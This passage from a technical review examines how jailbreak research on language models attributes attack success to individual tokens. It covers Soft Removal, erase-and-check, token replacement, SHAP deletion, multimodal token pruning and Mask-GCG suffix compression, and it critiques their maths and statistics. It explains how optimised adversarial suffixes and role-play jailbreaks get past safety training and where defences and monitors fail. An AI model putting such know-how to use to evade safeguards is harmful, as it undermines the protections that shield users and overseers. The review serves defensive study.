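The influence score does not measure the effect of shrinking a token. Hu and colleagues don't derive that effect, but it takes only a line of calculus. If $g_i$ is again the gradient of $\log P$ at token $i$, Soft Removal moves the embedding by $-(1-\beta)x_i$, so to first order

$$\Delta \log P \approx -(1-\beta)\, g_i \cdot x_i = -(1-\beta)\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_i\rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

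where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. The influence score is $\lVert g_i\rVert$ alone.

For example, a token with gradient $g_1 = (3, 4)$ and embedding $x_1 = (4, -3)$ has an influence score of 5, but $g_1 \cdot x_1 = 12 - 12 = 0$, so halving its embedding leaves $\log P$ unchanged to first order. A second token with $g_2 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (2, 0)$ has a score of only 1, but to first order, halving its embedding changes $\log P$ by $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = -1$, which cuts the probability of the affirmative sentence to about 37% of what it was.

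This could easily happen in a real model. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, of either sign. If gradients and embeddings were unrelated, a long gradient would still make a large effect more likely, but shrinking about half the top-ranked tokens would make the affirmative sentence more probable. Token Highlighter shrinks the whole critical set at once, so its first-order effect is the sum of these contributions, some of which may cancel. Yet the defence beat random shrinking by a wide margin, which suggests either that the top-ranked tokens tend to have a positive $g_i \cdot x_i$ or that the first-order estimate misses much of the effect of shrinking. Ranking by $g_i \cdot x_i$ would help to decide between these explanations and would need no extra passes through the model.

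There is good reason to doubt the first-order estimate at the values of β that matter. For one token, with the others held fixed, the exact change is

$$\log P(\beta x_i) - \log P(x_i) = -\int_\beta^1 g_i(t x_i)\cdot x_i \, dt,$$

where $g_i(t x_i)$ is the gradient once the embedding has shrunk to $t$ times its original size. At β = 0.3 the embedding has travelled 70% of the way to zero, and the gradient at the starting point may say little about the rest of the journey. The estimate also predicts that going from β = 0.4 to β = 0.3 increases the change in $\log P$ by only a sixth. AIM's collapse between those values doesn't contradict this, since a small change could push prompts that share a template over the same threshold together. But it makes the approximation look unsafe as a guide to which attacks will fail.

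### What shrinking does inside a Llama-type model

Llama 2 and Vicuna, which Hu and colleagues tested, rescale each position's vector before every attention layer and every multilayer perceptron, so setting β = 0.3 for a token doesn't simply reduce its effect to 30%. They rescale with RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced. RMSNorm divides a vector by $r$, the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

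Multiplying a vector by β also multiplies its root mean square by β, so the two factors cancel when RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes every output of RMSNorm as lying on an ellipsoid centred at the origin, whose shape depends only on the gain. The output therefore depends on the input's direction but not on its length, which is all that Soft Removal changes.

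The cancellation isn't quite exact, because implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Writing the gain as γ and entry-by-entry multiplication as ⊙,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\beta x) = \gamma \odot \frac{\beta x}{\sqrt{\beta^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}} = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{r^2 + \varepsilon/\beta^2}}.$$

So shrinking an embedding has the same effect on this reading as multiplying ε by 1/β², which is 4 for β = 0.5 and about 11 for β = 0.3. The size of the effect depends on how ε compares with $r^2$. Suppose $r$ is 0.02, a plausible size for the entries of an embedding. Shrinking to β = 0.3 removes 70% of the embedding's length, but the normalised vector that the first attention layer receives is only about 1% shorter with ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 10% shorter with ε = 10⁻⁵. Models with smaller embeddings would show a larger change, so it is worth checking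 ε and $r$ before relying on the approximation.

The rest of the effect comes through the residual stream. The first layer's attention output $a$ is added to the embedding itself, not to its normalised copy, so after Soft Removal the stream at that position contains $\beta x + a$ where it would have contained $x + a$. We can rewrite the new sum as

$$\beta x + a = \beta\left(x + \frac{a}{\beta}\right).$$

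The next RMSNorm nearly cancels the β outside the brackets, so Soft Removal at β = 0.3 has almost the same effect as leaving the embedding alone and multiplying attention's output at that position by 3.3. If the embedding is $x = (1, 0)$ and attention's output is $a = (0, 0.1)$, their sum points about 6° away from the original embedding. With the embedding scaled to 30%, the sum points about 18° away. The first multilayer perceptron receives this changed direction, and the change carries on into later layers. Shrinking the embedding therefore mainly makes the token easier for the rest of the network to overwrite.

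This also explains why ranking and shrinking can disagree systematically. Part of the gradient $g_i$ comes through the normalised embedding that the first attention layer takes as input. If ε were zero, changing the embedding's length would not change this input, so that part of the gradient would be exactly perpendicular to $x_i$, like the first token's gradient in the example above. The influence score counts this part in full, but Soft Removal barely changes the input it comes through. A token could therefore rank highly because the first attention layer is sensitive to the direction of its embedding, and shrinking the embedding would do little to test that.

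For the same reason, a jailbreak that still works under Soft Removal may need the tokens that were shrunk. Every later position can receive information from those tokens at close to full strength in the first layer and pass it to later layers. When AIM kept working at β = 0.4, the model could still use its top-ranked tokens. A jailbreak that fails is more informative because it shows that success depended on something the shrinking changed. That could be the token's presence or the balance between its embedding and the context added to it.

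Even β = 0 does not remove a token, although Hu and colleagues call this equivalent to hard removal. A zero embedding still occupies a position in the prompt. In the first attention layer of a Llama-type model, the raw score between that position and any later token is zero, but the softmax that converts scores into attention weights turns zero into a positive weight. The position therefore takes attention away from the others and contributes nothing. Its own raw scores are also all zero, so it gives equal weight to every position up to and including itself, and the first layer fills it with an average of information from the text so far. The next RMSNorm scales this average up to normal size, and later layers can then attend to the position as they would to any other.

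Deleting the token from the text has none of these effects, but unlike zeroing, it moves the tokens after it one position closer to the tokens before it. A jailbreak could therefore still work after one of these changes but not the other.

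## Deleting and replacing tokens

An experimenter can also test a token by deleting or replacing it. Deleting a token removes it from the model's input entirely, unlike shrinking its embedding. The result depends on what replaces the token and on which model the experimenter observes, which is the attacked chat model in some studies and a separate safety filter in others.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check soon after GCG appeared. It uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels text harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defence labels the original prompt harmful.

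The defence comes with a guarantee that takes one step to prove. Let $P$ be a harmful request and $\alpha$ a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions of $P+\alpha$ is exactly $P$, so if the filter flags $P$ on its own, erase-and-check must flag $P+\alpha$. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{erase-and-check flags } P+\alpha] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\text{filter flags } P] \quad\text{whenever } |\alpha| \leq d.$$

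The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's success rate on bare requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without generating any attacks. The rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task.

Two broader versions cover attacks that aren't suffixes. One erases every contiguous block of up to $d$ tokens, and the other erases every subset of up to $d$ tokens. The subset version quickly becomes impractical because the number of subsets grows roughly as $n^d$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, erasing up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

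The guarantee covers detection of the harmful request, not the cause of a jailbreak, and the theorem doesn't involve the chat model. Suppose someone appends a sentence about the weather to a harmful request. The chat model still refuses, but erase-and-check flags the prompt just as it would flag a working jailbreak. When the filter flags a shortened version, we learn that the remaining text contains a recognisable harmful request, but not whether the erased text would have made a chat model comply.

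Kumar and colleagues ran GCG against the DistilBERT filter, searching for suffixes that made it label harmful requests safe. Twelve-token suffixes were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero. They then deleted tokens one at a time, always choosing the one whose deletion most increased the filter's score for "harmful". Within nine deletions, the filter again recognised over 94% of the requests, even with 20-token suffixes. The deletions test which tokens an attack needs, but this attack only had to fool a classifier.

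### Replacing one token at a time

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, test the chat model itself. They replace one token of a successful jailbreak with a padding token, a filler that software normally uses to make texts equally long. The model answers the edited prompt, and GPT-4o judges whether the new reply is harmful. If $J$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the causal effect of token $i$ is

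$$\left| J(x) - J(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced}) \right|.$$

Every prompt in the test had already worked, so a score of 1 means the replacement ended the jailbreak. The score therefore tests whether the token was necessary. Zhao and colleagues tried every position in 500 GCG prompts and 500 AutoDAN prompts, and counted a jailbreak as stopped if any single replacement stopped it.

| Model | GCG prompts that survived every replacement | AutoDAN prompts that survived every replacement |
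|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 68.6% |

They remark that such analysis often shows that only a sparse subset of tokens drives a jailbreak's success, but these numbers can't establish that. A suffix counts as stopped whether one of its tokens is necessary or all 20 are, so the results fit general fragility as well as they fit a few trigger tokens. The test also doesn't keep a small set of tokens and remove the rest, which would be needed to show that the set is sufficient.

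Counting any success also makes a success by chance more likely with each token replaced. Suppose that each new reply to a 40-token prompt has a 3% probability of being harmless for reasons unrelated to the replaced token. The probability that at least one of the 40 replies is harmless is then $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70%, which is close to the result for GCG. Running each unedited prompt 40 times would show how much of the effect is due to chance. AutoDAN prompts are usually longer, so chance successes should be more common, yet more of these prompts still worked after every replacement. The difference between the two attacks is therefore probably real.

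Zhao and colleagues also averaged each token's effect over all the prompts that contained it. On Llama 2, the highest averages for GCG approached 0.7, and the top-ranked tokens included "Sure" and the template marker that closes the user's turn, which isn't part of the suffix. If the marker scored nearly 0.7, replacing it alone would account for nearly all of the 73.4% of GCG prompts that some replacement stopped, and we would learn little about the suffix tokens from the experiment.

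The GCG jailbreaks seem to depend on the marker in a way that most of the AutoDAN jailbreaks don't. The AutoDAN prompts contain the same marker, but no token's average effect exceeded 0.15. This is evidence against the explanation that replacing the marker simply breaks the chat format, so that the model can't answer anything.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that GCG prompts have an unusually concentrated pattern of token effects. They trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks from summary statistics of how much each token replacement changed the model's raw scores for the first token of its reply. The statistics included the range of the effects and their kurtosis, which tends to be high when a few effects are much larger than the rest. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was between 0.43 and 0.60 for GCG and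 between 0.80 and 0.87 for AutoDAN. Half the test prompts were jailbreaks, so labelling every prompt a jailbreak would have scored 0.67. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result to the varying length of prompts. First-token scores may also be a bad proxy for success, but if GCG relied on a few strong triggers, it should have been the easier attack to detect.

### What the layer and neuron results measure

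*SoK* also claims that safety mechanisms are concentrated in layers 2–12 and in 1–2% of neurons. The experiments behind this claim used harmful requests without any jailbreak, so they test what a model needs to refuse.

For the layer experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed runs of consecutive layers and checked whether the shortened model complied. For more than 91% of the requests on each model, at least one removal led to compliance. On Llama 2, the removals that led to compliance included layer 2 for about 76% of requests and almost never included layers beyond 13.

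For the neuron experiment, they trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. They selected the entries whose classifier weights were more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean and set them all to zero at once. The models then answered between 46.8% and 57.8% of requests harmfully, up from zero, so at least some of the selected entries matter for refusal. But the number of neurons is small mostly because of the cut-off. In a normal distribution, 1.2% of values lie that far from the mean, so this rule would select about 1% of the weights even if they were pure noise. The two shares reported for Llama 2 are 1.88% at layer 1 and 0.88% at layer 3.

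The location is also less clear-cut than "layers 2–12" suggests. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave a harmful answer when the researchers changed only some layers. Steering here means pushing the activations towards those of harmless requests.

| Layers changed | Selected neurons set to zero | Activations steered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
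| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Steering layers 22–28 alone still made the model answer over half the requests, so the decision to refuse isn't final by layer 12. Zeroing neurons in any one group of layers had much less effect than zeroing them across the whole model. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, with overlapping groups of neurons supporting the same refusal. That is plausible, although the three groups of layers leave out 11 of the model's 32. Even if refusal is redundant, that wouldn't show that a jailbreak has several pathways, since it might act before the model's harm signal divides or after it recombines.

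### Deleting the tokens with the highest Shapley values

Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, tried to get the benefit of erase-and-check from a single deletion. They ranked tokens with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, then deleted the top-ranked tokens and let the model answer the shortened prompt. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output as tokens are added in many random orders, so it can't show which combination of tokens mattered.

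Deleting the top 5% of tokens (about two in a 36-token prompt) reduced harmful replies from 100% to 20%, and deleting the top 20% (about seven) reduced them to about 5%. This appears to be stronger evidence that only a few tokens are necessary than the single replacements are, because the tokens to delete were chosen in advance from the ranking.

The evidence is narrow, though. The paper appeared in a minor venue, the *Computer Science & Information Technology* proceedings. Its comparison of ranking methods used one older model, Vicuna-7B-v1.5, with 100 AdvBench requests and 20-token GCG suffixes, and the deletion test presumably used the same prompts. Djema and colleagues didn't delete the same number of random tokens as a control. That control matters especially for GCG because Hu and colleagues found that weakening random tokens stopped many GCG prompts on a Vicuna model. The judge, Llama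 3.3, was also instructed to count nonsensical and empty replies as not harmful, so we can't infer from the 5% how often the model refused.

Their evidence that SHAP finds the suffix also contains an error. They write that the top 5% of tokens included all 20 suffix tokens on average, which would require a prompt of at least 400 tokens. They also say this coverage falls as they include more of the ranking, but a longer list can't contain fewer suffix tokens. They probably measured the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the suffix. If so, the two highest-ranked tokens in a typical prompt were nearly always suffix tokens, which is believable but a much weaker result.

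Deleting more tokens didn't always reduce harmful replies. When 15% to 45% of tokens were deleted, the rate of harmful replies varied from 5% to 13%. Djema and colleagues noticed that large gaps in the prompt sometimes led the model to improvise harmful text.

The number of tokens that matter also depends on the model tested. A second experiment used SHAP to find the tokens that made the DistilBERT filter label a GCG prompt safe. For attacks with the longest suffixes, 55% of the prompt had to be deleted before the filter detected about 75% of them. A few tokens may be needed to get an answer from Vicuna, while the signal that misleads DistilBERT may be spread across half the prompt.

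### Pruning tokens inside multimodal models

In *SafePTR* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Lyu and colleagues delete tokens partway through the computation instead of from the prompt. They study three models that accept images as well as text, and claim in the abstract that less than 1% of tokens in early-middle layers are responsible for unsafe behaviour.

They got that number by measuring, at each layer, how far every token's activation was from that of an instruction to answer safely, and marking the tokens whose distance exceeded a threshold. They marked 0.56–0.62% of tokens in LLaVA-1.5, 0.81–0.93% in MiniGPT-4 and 1.25–1.66% in DeepSeek-VL2, so the share in DeepSeek-VL2 exceeds the 1% in the abstract. A different threshold would have given different shares. A token can also be far from the safety instruction without causing the jailbreak, and some of the marked tokens represented background parts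 of an image.

The defence itself prunes the most distant 10% of tokens. Chen and colleagues varied this share on LLaVA-1.5, using two collections of image-based attacks:

| Tokens pruned | ASR on FigStep | ASR on MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Pruning the most distant 2.5% of tokens left about four-fifths of the attacks working. If less than 1% of tokens were responsible, this pruning should have removed nearly all of them and stopped most attacks. The success rate fell sharply between 2.5% and 5%, which is still a small share of the tokens but several times larger than the share given in the abstract.

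The defence removes tokens from only two layers (the seventh and eighth in LLaVA's numbering), then restores them from copies made in a parallel run without pruning. On FigStep, the ASR was 3.8% without this restoration and 1.6% with it. The attacks therefore seem to depend on what the pruned tokens contribute during those two layers, since restoring the tokens afterwards didn't make the attacks effective again. The same layers mattered in an earlier test, where removing all the activations of the modality that carried the attack for two to four early-middle layers lowered the ASR from 67.3% to 4.2%. Removing them in later layers had little effect.

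However, FigStep writes the harmful instruction as text in an image. Pruning image tokens may stop the model from reading the request, in which case a harmless reply wouldn't show how the attack got past the model's safety training. According to the paper's equations, the model also processes the safety instruction alongside the user's message, and that instruction alone may cause some refusals. It can't explain most of the reduction, since it was presumably also present when Chen and colleagues pruned 2.5% of tokens and the attacks mostly worked.

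### Jailbreaks with no compact part to delete

These deletion results mostly concern machine-made suffixes or requests hidden in images. Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on prompts written in fluent language, such as role-play and invented scenarios. They took 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama-Guard-3 labelled the replies, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

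Without any defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts, so the defences had jailbreaks to stop only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table gives attack success rates for the five defences tested on single messages.

| Defence | Method | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Erase-and-check | Filters versions with the end erased | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
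| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters, then takes a vote | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of tokens and has the model fill them in | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt, then takes a vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects statistically unusual text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

The sixth defence monitors conversations in which the user spreads a harmful request over four turns. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful ones.

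Pratap and colleagues rely mainly on the erase-and-check result when they discuss where the harmful content lies. The ASR was the same whether they erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, up to 198 tokens on average. They conclude that no contiguous region is responsible for the attack. But they erased tokens only from the end, so a critical stretch in the first half would never have been removed. If they followed Kumar and colleagues' design, they also sent the shortened prompts to a filter, so the experiment didn't test whether a shortened jailbreak still worked on the chat model.

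The erase-and-check numbers are also hard to reconcile with the published defence. Erase-and-check can block a prompt but can't make a model more compliant, yet DeepSeek-R1's ASR rose from zero to 11%. Either the replies or the judge's verdicts varied between runs, or the audit's version of the defence changed the prompt the model received. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 missed jailbreaks where every erased version was unsafe, although the original rule rejects a prompt if even one version is flagged.

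Pratap and colleagues' definition of a semantic jailbreak adds another problem. By definition, deleting a compact stretch of the prompt can't stop such a jailbreak. Experiments are needed to show whether the jailbreaks people actually use meet the definition, but they selected prompts by type of attack, without first testing each one for a compact critical part. They also set no length at which a subsequence stops being compact.

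The definition may not hold even for fluent text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, replacing a single token stopped between 28% and 36% of the AutoDAN prompts from working, and many of those prompts read as ordinary prose. Some of those failures may be due to chance, but any others came from prompts with a critical subsequence one token long.

The audit still gives good reason not to assume that defences built for suffixes will work on role-play. The perplexity detector, for example, never fired in 3,000 trials, because the role-play prompts weren't statistically unusual. This holds whether or not their harmful effect is spread over the whole prompt.

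### What goes in the token's place

A token has no effect on its own, only in comparison with something else. If $r$ is the replacement, a deletion or substitution experiment measures

$$\Delta_i(r) = J(x) - J(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced by } r),$$

and changing $r$ can change the answer. A word in a story prompt might be necessary when the alternative is a gap and unnecessary when the alternative is a synonym.

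Deleting a token moves every later token one position earlier and makes the deleted token's neighbours adjacent. If the experimenter turns the remaining tokens back into text, the tokeniser may also split that text differently. For example, deleting a token between "inter" and "net" could produce the single token "internet", whose embedding appeared nowhere in the original prompt. This is a particular concern for GCG suffixes, which contain many word fragments.

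A placeholder keeps the other tokens in position but has its own effect on the model. Models rarely learn to process padding tokens, because software normally hides them from the attention layers. Llama 2's tokeniser doesn't come with a padding token, and programmers often use the end-of-text marker instead. If that marker appears in the middle of a jailbreak, the model may treat everything before it as a separate document. The marker, rather than the loss of the original token, could then cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues mention a dash as another neutral replacement, and testing both would show how many of the token effects depend on the choice of placeholder.

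Filling the gaps with plausible text is a different test. Self-Denoised Smoothing asks the model to restore the masked words so that the prompt reads naturally. In a role-play prompt, the surrounding story often makes the missing words easy to guess, so the model may rebuild the jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues give this as the reason the defence didn't work reliably. Even a jailbreak that needed every masked word might survive this edit, because the model has put those words or close equivalents back.

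Paraphrasing, used as a defence against jailbreaks, changes most of the tokens and tries to preserve the meaning. If a role-play jailbreak still works after paraphrasing, its exact wording wasn't necessary, but the role-play itself may have been. A GCG suffix has no clear meaning to preserve, so a paraphrasing program has to drop the suffix or invent a meaning for it, which makes the test closer to deletion. To find out whether a jailbreak needs a particular word or only the idea it expresses, an experimenter would have to replace the word with a synonym, replace it with an unrelated word of the same grammatical type, and delete it, then compare several replies to each version.

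## Compressing optimised suffixes

Testing tokens one at a time can't show how many can be removed together. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) asked whether all the tokens in an adversarial suffix are necessary. Their attack, *Mask-GCG*, modifies GCG to drop suffix positions while it searches. They then counted the dropped positions, which gives a measure of how much of a suffix is unnecessary.

### What the learned weights measure

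Mask-GCG gives each suffix position $i$ a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the embedding there by it, so the model receives $p_i x_i$. Soft Removal does the same thing with one fixed factor, whereas Mask-GCG learns a separate factor for each position. It looks for weights that make this total loss small:

$$L_{\text{total}} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

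Here $y$ is the attack's target reply, $n$ is the number of suffix positions and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term shrinks as the target reply becomes more probable, and the second shrinks as the weights do. A position therefore keeps a high weight only if it makes the target reply sufficiently more probable. Mask-GCG prunes positions whose weights drop below a cut-off, but restores them if pruning raises the loss.

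Mu and colleagues don't spell out how much counts as enough, but one derivative shows it. If $g_i$ is again the gradient of $\log P$ at position $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial p_i} = -\,g_i \cdot x_i + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

so the weight rises when $g_i \cdot x_i$ is greater than $\lambda/n$ and falls when it is smaller. This is the signed product that Token Highlighter's influence score leaves out, so a token that pushes the model towards refusal loses weight here.

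The derivative also shows that importance here is relative to λ, which the researchers choose. A larger λ would push more weights down and make more of the suffix look redundant. The weights belong to positions rather than tokens, and GCG keeps swapping tokens as it searches, so the final weight at the seventh position may partly reflect tokens that are no longer there.

The loss check is more informative than the weights. Mask-GCG permanently prunes a position only after removing it and finding that the loss didn't rise. It keeps most of the remaining positions without testing them this way, because their weights never fell below the cut-off.

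### How many tokens Mask-GCG pruned

Mu and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and attacked Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B with suffixes that started at 20 or 30 tokens. Besides plain GCG, they added masks to I-GCG, a faster version of the search, and AmpleGCG, a model trained to generate suffixes. They measured pruning with the suffix compression ratio,

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{original length} - \text{final length}}{\text{original length}} \times 100\%.$$

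Each cell gives the average ratio for suffixes of 20 tokens, then 30 tokens:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Mean of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.8% / 9.9% | 5.2% / 10.5% | 1.4% / 2.1% | 4.1% / 7.5% |
| I-GCG | 0.2% / 0.7% | 4.1% / 5.4% | 0.3% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 2.4% |
| AmpleGCG | 2.0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 4.7% | 6.5% / 4.1% | 4.5% / 3.5% |

For plain GCG, compression removes an average of 0.8 tokens from 20-token suffixes and just over two from 30-token suffixes. I-GCG's ratio of 0.2% on Llama-2-7B means that about two tokens were removed from 50 suffixes totalling 1,000 tokens. The best single case, a 30-token suffix cut to 18, is far from typical, since no average in the table is much above three tokens removed.

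Strictly, the answer to the subtitle's question is no, because some suffixes work with fewer tokens than they started with. But judging by the numbers, most tokens seem to matter. Mu and colleagues say this in their abstract, although they present the paper mainly as a discovery of redundancy.

Mask-GCG also puts the share of "high-impact" tokens at about 83%, but it doesn't define the term or give the figure for each model, so the number is hard to interpret. In a 30-token suffix, 83% is about 25 tokens. Mask-GCG pruned about two on average, which leaves roughly three that were neither high-impact nor pruned. These might have had middling weights, or they might have been pruned and then restored.

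This 83% isn't directly comparable with Token Highlighter's top 25%, which is a quota that Hu and colleagues set for every message, harmful or not. The 83% is a share of the suffix alone, and depends on λ and on whatever cut-off defines high impact. In a 36-token prompt with a 20-token suffix, the quota selects nine tokens, all of which could be among the roughly 17 that make up 83% of the suffix.

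### Whether the shorter suffixes worked as well

Mu and colleagues conclude that pruning doesn't reduce the ASR. For plain GCG, they found the following success rates:

| Model | 20 tokens, GCG | 20 tokens, Mask-GCG | 30 tokens, GCG | 30 tokens, Mask-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74% | 66% | 80% | 76% |

They support the conclusion by pointing to overlapping confidence intervals. On Llama-2-13B with 20 tokens, the 95% interval is 61.8–86.2% for GCG and 52.9–79.1% for Mask-GCG. But the intervals overlap largely because the sample is only 50 requests. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent, the interval for the change in success rate from GCG to Mask-GCG runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 10, so Mask-GCG could have made a quarter of the attacks fail or slightly improved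 them.

Failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing that two success rates are equal. To show equivalence, researchers first choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. With success rates near 75%, measuring the difference to within 5 points either way would take about 580 requests per method, more than the 520 in AdvBench. (Comparing outcomes request by request could reduce that number, since both methods attacked the same requests.)

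Combining the six comparisons in the table gives better evidence. GCG succeeded in 237 of 300 attempts and Mask-GCG in 232, a fall of 1.7 percentage points. The margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so a large average loss is unlikely. I-GCG and AmpleGCG add little evidence because nearly all their attacks worked with or without masks.

All these rates come from a keyword judge, which would still count an attack as a success if pruning had turned a harmful answer into nonsense. Mask-GCG's check on the loss has a similar weakness, because it only tests whether the target reply is still probable, and the model may give that reply without going on to answer the request.

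### Why equal success does not reveal spare tokens

Mask-GCG prunes tokens while the search is still running. The experiment therefore shows that a shorter working suffix exists, but even a perfect match in ASR wouldn't show that GCG's finished suffixes would keep working with some of their tokens removed. Suppose the current suffix consists of tokens A, B, C and D. Mask-GCG prunes D, and the search then replaces B with E. The final suffix A, E, C may work even though A, B, C would have failed.

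The check on the loss partly answers this. Removing the position didn't raise the loss at the time of pruning, so the position was unnecessary in the suffix as it stood. But that suffix may not have been a working jailbreak yet. Halfway through a search, some positions may hold tokens that aren't useful yet, and a longer search might have found better ones.

The check can also make a suffix look less redundant than it is. Mask-GCG restores a position if removing it raises the loss at all, even if the jailbreak would still work without it. So the compression ratio could overestimate or underestimate how many tokens in a finished suffix are spare.

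The pruning ratio also seems to depend on how long the search runs. Mu and colleagues attribute GCG's higher ratios on the Llama models to the many opportunities to prune, and I-GCG's low ratios on the smaller models to how quickly it finishes. GCG also took about 15 times as long on Llama-2-7B as on Vicuna, where its ratio was lowest. A low ratio may therefore mean the search ended before Mask-GCG had tried many positions. Attacks on Vicuna don't seem to need every token, since Mask-GCG pruned 6.5% of AmpleGCG's 20-token suffixes on the same model.

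Another problem with the 30-token results is that Mu and colleagues padded these suffixes with exclamation marks before the search. Going from 20 to 30 tokens raised the average number pruned from 0.8 to about 2.3, but the extra pruned tokens could be exclamation marks that GCG never replaced. The higher ratio would then reflect how the researchers set up the suffixes. The paper doesn't report how many of the pruned tokens were exclamation marks, which would settle this.

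Mu and colleagues didn't test the parts of their method separately. They say they prioritised the redundancy hypothesis and that consistent results across models make such tests unnecessary. But consistent results can't show whether the learned weights help choose which tokens to prune. A control could test this by proposing random positions for pruning and applying the same check on the loss. If it pruned as many tokens, some tokens would still be redundant, but the weights would not indicate which tokens matter.

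### Pruning finished prompts

A cleaner test would delete as many tokens as possible from a finished suffix, without changing the others, while the jailbreak still works. No published study appears to do this for jailbreaks. Two earlier papers did something similar with optimised prompts that make a model produce a particular text.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that make a model write a chosen sentence or phrase. They then deleted each token in turn, kept a shortened prompt that still produced exactly the same text, and repeated this until any further deletion changed the output. They never changed the remaining tokens to compensate for a deletion.

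On Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, 73.2% of the 208 prompts could lose at least one token, and those prompts lost 2.6 on average. Pruning therefore removed about 19% of all the tokens, several times Mask-GCG's average. The number of tokens removed varied a lot between models. Pythia-12B's prompts lost 2.9 tokens out of ten, OLMo-7B's lost 1.2, and those for the chat-trained version of OLMo-7B lost only 0.4. The last figure may be the most relevant to jailbreaks, which target chat models, but it comes from 104 prompts on one model.

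Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that suffixes contain spare tokens because the algorithm has to fill a fixed number of positions. They noticed that allowing more than ten tokens only added useless ones, which is consistent with GCG's 30-token suffixes being more compressible. Digits, punctuation and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the tokens they pruned but only 24.1% of those they kept. Mask-GCG likewise gave low weights to punctuation and function words.

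They also found that some tokens can be replaced but not removed. They tried 10,000 common tokens in each position of the pruned prompts, and about 76% of the prompts' tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some of these were what the researchers call fillers, which had many unrelated substitutes even though deleting them made the prompt fail. In those cases, some token seems to be required in the position, but not that particular one. A compression ratio counts a filler as necessary, just like a token that has no substitute.

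In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) removed or replaced random tokens in 20-token GCG prompts for chat models and checked whether the model still produced the exact target text. Changing one token broke over 70% of the prompts on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Because they chose the tokens at random, the share of prompts that survived one removal estimates the share of tokens that can be removed individually. That share was under 30%, or fewer than six tokens out of 20.

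When Cherepanova and Zou removed all the punctuation at once, 97% of the prompts stopped working. This is compatible with the low weights that Mask-GCG gave to punctuation, because a single comma can be unnecessary even if the prompt fails without any punctuation. Punctuation marks are common in prompts optimised for Llama 2, so the prompts may have lost several tokens together.

Producing an exact sentence is also a stricter requirement than getting past a refusal, because both studies count a prompt as broken if the model changes a single word of the sentence, while a jailbreak can succeed with many different replies. In Zhao and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the GCG jailbreaks on Llama 2 still worked whichever single token was replaced. Finished jailbreak suffixes could therefore contain more spare tokens than these prompts do.

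### Why fragile suffixes can still have spare tokens

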